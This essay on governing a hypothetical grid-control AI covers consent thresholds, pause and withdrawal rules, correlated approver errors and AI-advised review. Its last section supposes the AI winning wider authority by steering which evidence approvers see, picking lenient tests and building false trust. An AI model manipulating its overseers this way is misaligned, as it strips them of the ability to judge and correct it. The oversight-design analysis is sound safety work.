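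The Act also shows that a duty to review is weak without consequences for ignoring it. It requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on every emergency in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee did this twice in 1980, and there is no public record of another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in 2005. The House has also switched off the Act's fast-track procedure when its majority did not want a vote. In 2021 it did so for one member's resolution on the COVID-19 emergency, then for all resolutions on that emergency after he introduced an identical one.

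### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal dealt with the opposite worry. It lifted UN sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Under the Security Council's usual procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions, even if Iran had broken the deal.

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, included a mechanism known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, rather than on reimposing sanctions (UN News, 2025). If that resolution failed, the old sanctions would return automatically, so a veto could end the relief but not preserve it.

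France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19, four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations press release *10,001st Meeting*. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions came back on September 27.

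The mechanism worked as intended, but its use had drawbacks. Nobody had to rule on whether Iran had broken the deal, although the three governments called its violations "clear and deliberate" and Iran's foreign minister said that Iran had acted in good faith. The sanctions returned in law at once, but their effect depended on every other state applying them, and the Europeans had to urge states to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran then moved to suspend an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors. Even a justified withdrawal may leave everyone less safe if it causes inspectors to lose access.

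The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* notes that the right to trigger snapback was also due to expire in October 2025, and that the Europeans planned to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension. They offered one if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. When Iran did not accept, they had to act within weeks or lose the power. The approvers of the grid AI should keep their right to withdraw its authority for as long as the AI has it, so that no deadline pushes them into using that right.

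### An update rule for AI chips

The most detailed proposal of this kind for AI, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would add a small processor to each chip used to train and run large models, and seal both in a protective enclosure. The processor would check what the chip was doing and enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Updating the rules would require more than one government.

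In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a system in which a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the chips' rules. Each chip checks the signatures against public keys installed when it was assembled. Each set of rules specifies when it expires, for example after three months, and the chip then locks until its owner installs a current set. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old set's expiry date.

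Requiring unanimity protects each state from rules aimed at it. Aarne and Petrie warn that under a voting system, other states could combine to slow down the type of chip that one state mostly uses, or to force a leading state to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

But a new rule usually restricts what AI developers may do, so it is a withdrawal of authority in the sense used for the grid AI, and it needs every approver's consent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that rules can then tighten only as fast as the most risk-tolerant approver allows, and that a larger group will tend to include someone even more tolerant. If each approver independently has a 70% chance of agreeing that a new danger justifies a rule, three approvers will all agree 34% of the time, five 17% and ten less than 3%.

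Expiry is a crude, partial remedy for this. With five approvers, three can lock every chip by refusing to extend the current rules, but four can't make the rules even slightly stricter. Cautious approvers could threaten a shutdown to win stricter rules, though they might have to carry it out to be believed.

If rules expired and only a unanimous vote could renew them, any approver could demand concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie call this danger holding the system hostage. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

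Letting a majority extend the rules prevents one approver from doing this, but two out of three still could. If any one approving state could extend them, it could join the others in signing stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones. It could then keep running its chips under the old rules, because the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist.

The overlap condition does not prevent this, because it only guarantees that someone signed both documents. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to produce conflicting versions. The grid company could use similar devices, which would also give a withdrawal a higher number than the grant it replaced. Aarne and Petrie also suggest having chips report which rules they are running, though a state could evade this by claiming that some of its chips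 had been lost in transit.

A chip whose rules expire could also fall back to a minimal set of permanent rules instead of locking. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggested that these rules only limit the number of connected chips. Such a fallback would prevent governments from using compulsory updates to impose ever more intrusive rules, and would make a failed negotiation less disastrous. But in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent rules without the users' cooperation.

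Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It would reassure chip owners but prevent governments from adding restrictions when they discovered new dangers. Aarne and Petrie think it could make sense if the rules began very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and loosened as evidence of safety accumulated. A ratchet would be a mistake for the grid AI, because the AI's dangers may appear only after it starts switching.

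The whole scheme is still a design. The 2024 report describes a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Aarne and Petrie themselves suspect that agreements would be more stable if they relied on verification alone, with no rules enforced by the chips. If one side cheated under such an agreement, the other could abandon it immediately, whereas chips with built-in rules would keep restraining the honest side.

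A worried approver will often want to narrow the AI's mandate rather than stop the AI completely. The grid company could let any two approvers restore an earlier version of the mandate, such as the one that required the AI to announce each operation and wait ten minutes for objections. The approvers have already accepted that version, and the dispatchers have worked with it.

### Problems with easy withdrawal

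An approver who can stop the AI alone can demand something for not doing so, as a lone holdout can under a unanimity rule. The 14-day pause limits that demand to about $0.4 million, the value of two weeks of savings. If each approver could pause only once a year without another's support, the five approvers could stop the AI for at most 70 days a year, at a cost of about $1.9 million. Two approvers acting together could demand more because they can end the mandate. But they could also have blocked it at the start, so easy withdrawal extends their leverage without reducing the number of people an owner has to satisfy.

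Someone could also abuse the power to withdraw authority. A company that sells a rival AI might persuade an approver to pause this one just before the contract comes up for renewal. An attacker who steals one approver's key could pause the AI during a storm, when the dispatchers are busiest. Requiring written reasons and a quick review would discourage the rival but do little against the thief. The controls could ask the approver to confirm a pause on a separate device, provided that the check took seconds and the AI stopped if the approver did not answer. A thief might still be able to cause a short pause, which the company would have to accept in order to have a reliable way to stop the AI.

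The hardest objection is that withdrawal may do more harm than leaving the AI in control. The dispatchers may be out of practice, or the company may have cut the night shift below the number needed to run the network. The approvers should then compare the AI's chance of causing a blackout tonight with that of the dispatchers who would replace it. If the AI has a 1% chance of causing one during a storm and the dispatchers have a 3% chance, the approvers should wait until the storm passes, even if they are certain the AI has a fault.

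This argument gets stronger the longer the AI operates, and the owner can deliberately strengthen it by dismissing dispatchers. The approvers could therefore make the AI's authority conditional on a successful handover drill every quarter. If the dispatchers failed a drill, the AI would go back to announcing its operations while they retrained, well before the point where nobody could safely stop it.

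Some changes reduce one party's power and increase another's, so calling them withdrawals is misleading. Suppose the company also runs a second AI whose only job is to block dangerous commands from the first. Two approvers could vote to narrow the second AI's authority, which would look like a withdrawal but let the first AI do more. Moving control of six substations from one AI to another reduces one AI's authority and expands the other's. Restrictions on AI chips also shift relative power, since a limit on the largest training runs constrains the leading country more than its rivals.

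The company could split such changes into parts. Taking the six substations away from the first AI would need two consents and take effect immediately. Giving them to the second AI would need four consents, and dispatchers would operate them until then. Where a change can't be split, as with the AI that blocks dangerous commands, it should need four consents if it lets any system do more or leaves fewer decisions to humans.

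### Waiting periods and emergency grants

A waiting period between the vote and the expansion taking effect gives approvers a chance to notice mistakes before they do damage, and to report stolen keys or threats. The theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days, so a delay of a few days could have been too short. A 30-day delay would cost the grid company about $0.8 million in savings per expansion.

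During the wait, a single objection should be enough to trigger another vote. If each approver has a 20% chance of noticing something new in those 30 days, at least one will do so 67% of the time, but at least two will only 26% of the time. The company could allow each approver one such objection per proposal, so that nobody could postpone a proposal forever.

Withdrawals should take effect without a waiting period. The Iran snapback reasonably allowed 30 days for negotiation because sanctions work slowly, but a faulty AI can cause a blackout in minutes. Under the chip proposal, as Petrie and Aarne recognize, if a chip needs a new license only every three months, its owner can ignore a stricter rule for that long. David Dalrymple, who helped develop the idea, suggested in a talk (Dalrymple 2025, in *flexHEG*) that chips might accept new rules as often as every ten minutes, so that governments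 could respond to an AI catastrophe. He also wanted a quorum to be able to change the quorum.

Frequent checks make the AI vulnerable to network failures. If the substation controls needed a fresh signal from the approvers every ten minutes, any outage longer than that would stop the AI. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, which would let even isolated chips receive them. A separate one-way radio link could carry stop commands to the substations, and would keep working if the main network failed.

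Emergencies create pressure to expand the AI's authority fast. An ice storm may bring down so many lines that the dispatchers want the AI to take over more substations immediately, and they can't wait 30 days. The approvers could prepare by agreeing in advance, with four consents, on a storm mandate that covers a tested list of substations and takes effect when the weather service issues a particular warning. The approvers can't foresee every emergency, so the company also needs a way to grant authority quickly.

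| Decision | Consents | Takes effect | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 4 of 5 | After 30 days | After a year, unless four renew it |
| Pause | 1 of 5 | At once | After 14 days |
| Withdrawal | 2 of 5 | At once | When four approve a new grant |
| Emergency grant | 3 of 5 | At once | After 72 hours |

The yearly expiry matters because approvers get busy. When a grant comes up for renewal, an approver's inaction counts as a refusal, whereas under a withdrawal rule it leaves the AI's authority in place. Congress could skip the six-month reviews under the National Emergencies Act for decades because an emergency continued whether or not Congress met to discuss it.

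The emergency grant fails the overlap condition, since three approvers can make one and the other two can end it. During a storm, repeated handovers between the AI and the dispatchers would be worse than leaving either in charge throughout. So once two approvers have ended an emergency grant, restoring it before the storm is over should take four consents. The company would also have to stop the owner from asking for a new grant every 72 hours. It could allow three emergency grants in any year, about nine days in all, and require a full vote for anything beyond that.

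## When approvers make the same mistake

The error rates calculated so far, for both granting and withdrawing the grid AI's authority, assume that approvers err independently. But approvers who read the same test report or ask the same AI for advice will sometimes all make the same mistake. Even a small amount of shared error removes most of the protection that a high threshold appears to give.

### What shared error does to the arithmetic

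Suppose that one time in five, all five approvers judge as one, perhaps because they all rely on the supplier's test report. The rest of the time they judge independently, and each of them is still wrong 10% of the time. The chance that a 4-of-5 rule lets a bad expansion through is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.046% = 2.04%.

With fully independent approvers the risk was 0.046%, so it is now about 44 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which depends on neither the threshold nor the number of approvers. Requiring all five approvers to consent would lower the risk only to 2.001%, and adding more approvers would never bring it below 2%. The group is still better than a single approver, who would let through 10%.

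The 2% floor is the chance that the approvers make a single shared judgment, multiplied by the chance that this judgment is wrong. Halving either number halves the floor. The company can therefore lower the floor by giving the approvers separate sources or by improving the source they share.

Shared errors also make withdrawing the AI's authority less reliable. When each approver independently had a 60% chance of noticing a fault and any one of them could stop the AI, the group missed 1% of faults. If the approvers share a single judgment a fifth of the time, the group misses about 9%.

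A unanimous vote also becomes weaker evidence than a split one. Four approvals and one refusal leave odds of 729 to 1 that an expansion is good, because the refusal shows that the approvers weren't judging as one. Five approvals leave odds of only about 33 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 if the approvers were always independent. If they judged as one in 40% of votes, a unanimous vote would fall just short of the 95% confidence that the company's stakes require. Real approvers don't switch neatly between judging as one and judging independently, so the exact figures mean little, but the company shouldn't find a 5–0 vote much more reassuring than a 4–1 vote.

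Krishna Ladha worked out a more general result in 1992. He showed that Condorcet's theorem survives correlated votes in a large group, as long as the average covariance between voters is small enough. The reason lies in how much the share of correct votes varies from one decision to the next. If each of n approvers is right with probability p, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), the variance of that share is

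p × (1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding approvers shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. In the grid example, where ρ is 0.2, five approvers are equivalent by this measure to fewer than three independent ones, and a thousand to about five. Adding approvers helps much more if the new ones use their own sources, because the average correlation then falls as the group grows.

Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation makes a jury whose members are all alike less reliable, and that adding members to such a jury can make it worse until it reaches a certain size. Negative correlation makes a jury more reliable. Approvers would be negatively correlated if each tended to be right where the others were wrong.

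### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this method's assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

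The researchers gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

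The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

The students made the same mistakes because they had trouble with the same difficult points, not because they had copied from each other. The shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, the program had to decide whether three radar echoes lay on a straight line. More than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. The student with the most experience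 of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Knight and Leveson tested one small program written by students, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Some advocates of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work.

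The grid AI's approvers could have the same trouble. Five people working in separate offices may all fail to ask how the AI behaves when an ice storm brings down several lines at once, because the question is hard to think of.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, so medication is one of the few areas where researchers have studied a two-person rule in everyday use. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, of which ten were observational and three were randomized trials, one in a simulated setting. According to PSNet's summary of the review, only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking, and none found less harm to patients.

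*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a 29% reduction. If the second nurse had worked independently and caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to the abstract reproduced by IVTeam, the nurses nearly always did the required double-checks but rarely did them independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what answer to expect. Primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at preventing errors or making them less serious. Each double-check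 took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) adds that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a double-check that the rules didn't require. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion have a real doubt, so the colleague checks more carefully. Or perhaps careful nurses both ask more often and make fewer mistakes. It is hard to separate these explanations with an observational study.

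Some evidence favors double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, found that an error was less likely to be harmful if two people had checked the medication. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies are scarce but defended independent checks for selected uses. The research is weak overall, but it gives the grid company a reason to worry about an auditor who starts by reading the chief engineer's conclusions.

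### Guards who rely on other guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards might produce less security. Sagan gave three reasons, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. In a common-mode error, one cause defeats every layer of protection at once. Shirking means each person does less because others are also on duty. Overcompensation happens when people who feel well protected take more risks.

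All three could affect the grid company. The approvers might all trust the same report, each might read less carefully because four others are reading too, and the owner might propose bolder expansions, assuming the approvers will catch anything dangerous.

Even moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of having a group of approvers. Suppose each approver studies half of the proposals and signs the rest without reading them. A 4-of-5 rule then lets through about 26% of bad expansions, compared with 10% for a single approver who studies every proposal. The group does worse than the single approver once its members sign slightly more than a third of proposals unread.

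Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added other effects, such as guards no longer believing they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that these effects had occurred at certain nuclear plants after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered stricter security. But he pointed out that his arguments don't prove that extra guards bring no substantial benefit, and that Sagan had acknowledged the same limit in his own. Companies adding guards or a fifth approver have to work out how people will behave once there are more of them.

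### One AI advising every approver

The approvers will probably use AI to read a long safety file. If they all use the same model, that model becomes a common source of error, as the compromised signing software was for Bybit's signers. Using different models helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

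Brand names are a poor guide to which models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, so the gap may not all be error, but the firms' judgments clearly weren't independent.

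Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. It then divides the remainder by the largest remainder possible. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

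Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a more capable Llama model to be 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If an approver's AI assistant resembles the grid AI, it may mark the grid AI's work too generously. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice tasks and did not establish that it causes the bias.

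Both teams tested models alone, so their results don't show how many of a model's mistakes people adopt when it advises them. Bad approvals rise steeply as people adopt more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose five approvers, each wrong 10% of the time when judging alone, all consult one AI that is also wrong 10% of the time. If each follows its advice a quarter of the time and otherwise judges alone, a 4-of-5 rule lets through 0.43% of bad expansions. That rises to 2.6% if each follows it half the time, and 7.8% at four times in five.

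A more accurate AI doesn't solve the problem. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time and the approvers follow it four times in five, each approver's error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%, but the group approves 1.6% of bad expansions instead of 0.046%. It also refuses fewer good ones, 2.4% instead of 8.1%, but that doesn't make up for the extra bad approvals when the loss from a bad expansion is 19 times the gain from a good one.

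Companies may go further and let an AI act as an approver. Gekker and colleagues warn that having one AI agent review another's actions is less secure than using two people, because agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. They want reviewers with different knowledge and fairly unrelated errors, and they recommend human review, hardware-enforced limits or mathematical proof instead of relying on agents to check each other.

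AI reviewers also have trouble telling correct code from wrong code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review code written by themselves and each other, and paired each wrong piece of code with a correct one by the same model. Seven lenient models, including four versions of Claude, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. Three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Depending on the model, reviewers told the two apart in only 4–19% of pairs. They had limited information, and a reviewer that could run its own tests might do better.

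### Remedies and what they cost

Giving approvers separate evidence addresses the cause most directly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that if an AI reviews another AI's code without an outside statement of what the code should do, it can only check the code against itself. The approvers would be in a similar position if the supplier's report were their only evidence. They need a standard written before the trial and at least one set of results that the supplier didn't produce.

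Suppose a second trial, run by the auditor, reduces how often the approvers effectively act as a single approver from 20% of the time to 5%. The chance of approving a bad expansion then falls from 2.04% to 0.54%. If half of all proposals are bad and approving a bad one causes $190 million of damage, the second trial prevents about $1.4 million of expected damage per proposal. A winter of simulator tests run by the auditor might cost less than that, but building a separate test network would probably cost more.

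The company should also limit how many approvers rely on the same source. If two of the five always vote alike because they read the same report, while the other three judge independently, the group approves 0.28% of bad expansions. If three vote alike, the figure is 1.9%. If four do, it is 10%, no better than one approver, because one report can lead to all four consents. Besides checking who controls each key, as an auditor should have done for the Ronin bridge, the company should therefore check who informs each approver.

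Private first judgments, which the grid company's procedure already includes, are easier to arrange, and they keep approvers from being primed by each other's answers, as the second nurse was. They also slow the procedure and prevent approvers from learning from each other before they judge. Approvers can recover most of that learning by discussing the evidence afterwards and then voting, with the first judgments kept on record. If three approvers change their minds after the chief engineer speaks, the regulator can ask why. But private judgment only prevents copying, and Knight and Leveson's students still made the same mistakes when they worked alone.

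Using different AI models is the weakest of these measures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting didn't always select the right one. Variety can also mean using worse models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike.

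*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested this more directly. Fixed rules combined with an AI checker reduced serious errors by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with permissions alone, whichever AI agent the researchers left out of the analysis. When they replaced a checker that was a copy of the agent's own model with a different model, serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6. Using a different model as the checker may help, but this experiment was too small to establish that.

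The grid company could make its approvers more independent by having some of them reach their first judgment without any AI. It would need at least two such approvers, because if there were only one, the other four could still pass a bad proposal. They would take longer, and they might miss details in a long file that an AI would find.

Approvers with different expertise can notice different problems. In a training exercise for hospital staff, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants correctly handled a median of six out of eight planted errors and hazards. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, and physicians were better at spotting a documented allergy. A physician paired with a nurse or healthcare assistant would probably catch more errors than two physicians would.

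A 4-of-5 rule, however, can let through a flaw that only one approver understands. If only the chief engineer sees a problem with the protection relays (the devices that disconnect a damaged line), only she will refuse, and the other four can still approve the proposal. The more the approvers specialize, the more often this will happen. The company could require each specialist to certify their own area before the general vote, much as officials in Betts and Waxman's proposal would each certify one point about a launch order. Each specialist would then have a veto and could abuse it, so the certificate should cover a narrow question with an answer that someone else can check.

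Planted test cases can show whether these measures work. The auditor would occasionally send the approvers a realistic proposal with a hidden flaw, in a form that the substation controls would reject even with five signatures. If two independent approvers each err 10% of the time, both would be fooled in about three of 300 such cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, both would be fooled in about eight. A company that gets two real proposals a year would have too few ordinary votes to detect this difference.

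But 300 test cases take up a lot of time that approvers could spend on real proposals, and proving a very low failure rate takes many more. To be 95% sure that the group approves no more than 0.046% of bad expansions, the company would need about 6,500 test cases without a single approval. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software and other software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that where the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

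A smaller set of cases would still be useful for finding specific weaknesses. If all five approvers miss a flaw that appears only in an ice storm, the company knows what to test next. But the auditor can plant only flaws they have thought of, and may share the approvers' blind spots. Engineers from another grid company, who have dealt with different accidents, could write some of the cases.

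## When the AI persuades its own approvers

Approvers can all trust the same flawed evidence by accident, but an AI could also lead them to it. The grid AI might argue for its own expansion because the supplier told it to win the contract, because its training rewarded it for getting requests approved, or because it has acquired aims nobody intended. It could win consent without lying, by influencing which facts the approvers learn. It also has a legitimate reason to talk to them, since they need to know how it works.

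### What experiments have measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. The AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did. They beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. After eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind it.

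The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the debaters' pace. Conversations with more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

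In the fourth experiment, participants could give real money, part of a £1 bonus, to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. A conversation moved opinions by about ten points, versus about seven for a 200-word message. Telling the AI to argue with facts and evidence worked best but made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with others. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

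In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In some debates the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81% compared with human opponents who lacked them. Without the facts, its lead over human opponents was not statistically significant. The team first reported that the personal facts had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error (corrected p = 0.07). Together, the experiments suggest that the grid company should worry less about what the AI knows about each approver than about how much it can tell them.

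### From survey participants to approvers

These experiments differ from a vote on the grid AI. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on the task and bore no responsibility for the result. An approver has weeks, advisers and access to the test data, and must sign a decision with written reasons. Professional knowledge probably helps approvers resist persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Salvi and colleagues also found no significant effect on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

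Other differences favor the AI. It could talk to approvers for months instead of minutes, and it may have more information about its own behavior than anyone else involved. An approver checking a claim about the AI's past behavior may have to use logs that the AI wrote. None of the three studies tested people whose job includes saying no, so the size of the effect on approvers is unknown.

Even a modest persuasive effect would matter. If persuasion raised each approver's chance of wrongly approving a bad expansion from 10% to 20%, a 4-of-5 rule would let through 0.67% of bad expansions instead of 0.046%, about 15 times as many, assuming the approvers err independently. The true rate would probably be higher, because approvers persuaded by the same AI are unlikely to err independently.

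### A persuader who chooses the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether controlling the evidence helps a persuader even if the audience is rational and knows what the persuader wants. Their example is a prosecutor who must report the results of an investigation honestly but can decide what to investigate.

The same model fits the grid AI if it can influence how its trial works. Suppose the approvers start out 30% sure that an expansion is safe and consent once they are 50% sure. With no evidence they refuse. With a perfect test they consent only when the expansion is safe, which is 30% of the time. The AI gets more approvals with a lenient test that every safe expansion passes and that an unsafe one passes three times in seven. Of 100 proposed expansions, 30 are safe and pass, and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones also pass. An expansion that passes therefore has a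 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the approvers to consent. They approve 60 of the 100 expansions, and half of those are unsafe.

The approvers know exactly how lenient the test is, and consenting is still reasonable by their own standard. The AI cannot change their average confidence over all possible results, which must be 30%. But it can maximize the chance of consent by arranging a test whose favorable results are barely convincing and whose unfavorable results are conclusive. That maximum is the starting confidence divided by the confidence required, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A trial in a mild winter comes close to such a test, because a safe AI will pass and many unsafe ones will too.

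Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car won't suit them so that the others believe him. The grid AI could likewise build trust by admitting that some of its proposals are unsafe. Approvers who saw it withdraw two proposals might conclude that the third must be good, when it is only good enough to win approval.

The model assumes that the approvers agree on the starting probability, update it correctly and know how the test works. It also assumes that the AI commits to the test before seeing the result and then reports it honestly. In a review of later work, Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcome is the same if the persuader can hide results but can't fake them, provided that everyone knows how much the persuader set out to learn. An AI that can fake results and a test that nobody fully understands are both outside the model and more dangerous.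 In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies the model to persuasive AI, an economist points out that it is usually impossible to define every possible state of the world. The approvers can't list every way a switching AI might fail, so they can't work out how often an unsafe one would pass.

The AI's advantage also depends on the decision being all or nothing. If the approvers granted authority in proportion to their confidence that the AI is safe, say three substations out of ten at 30%, the choice of test would not change how much authority it received on average. Giving three substations to an AI that is probably unsafe would be foolish, but expanding its authority in small steps, each with its own test, would still leave it less to gain from persuading the approvers at any one vote.

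### What more approvers add

If all five approvers see the same presentation and apply the same standard, they all consent or all refuse. The AI gets approval 60% of the time under any threshold, even with 50 approvers.

The number of approvals required matters if the approvers have different standards. Suppose they require 50%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 90% confidence. Under a 3-of-5 rule the AI has to satisfy the approver who requires 60%, and wins approval half the time (0.3/0.6). Under a 4-of-5 rule it has to satisfy the one who requires 75%, and wins 40% of the time (0.3/0.75). It has to satisfy the strictest approver only if the rule requires that approver's consent. It then wins 33% of the time (0.3/0.9), slightly more than the 30% it would get from a perfect test, and one unsafe expansion in 21 gets through, compared with three in seven when 50% confidence is enough.

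Requiring more consents makes the company more cautious only if the approvers' evidence is independent. When the AI controls the evidence, requiring five consents adds no caution. At least one required approver, probably the auditor, should therefore apply the full 95% standard that the company's stakes call for. That standard alone would limit the AI to 32% and let through about 2% of unsafe expansions. The company would then depend heavily on one person, whom others may try to bribe or threaten.

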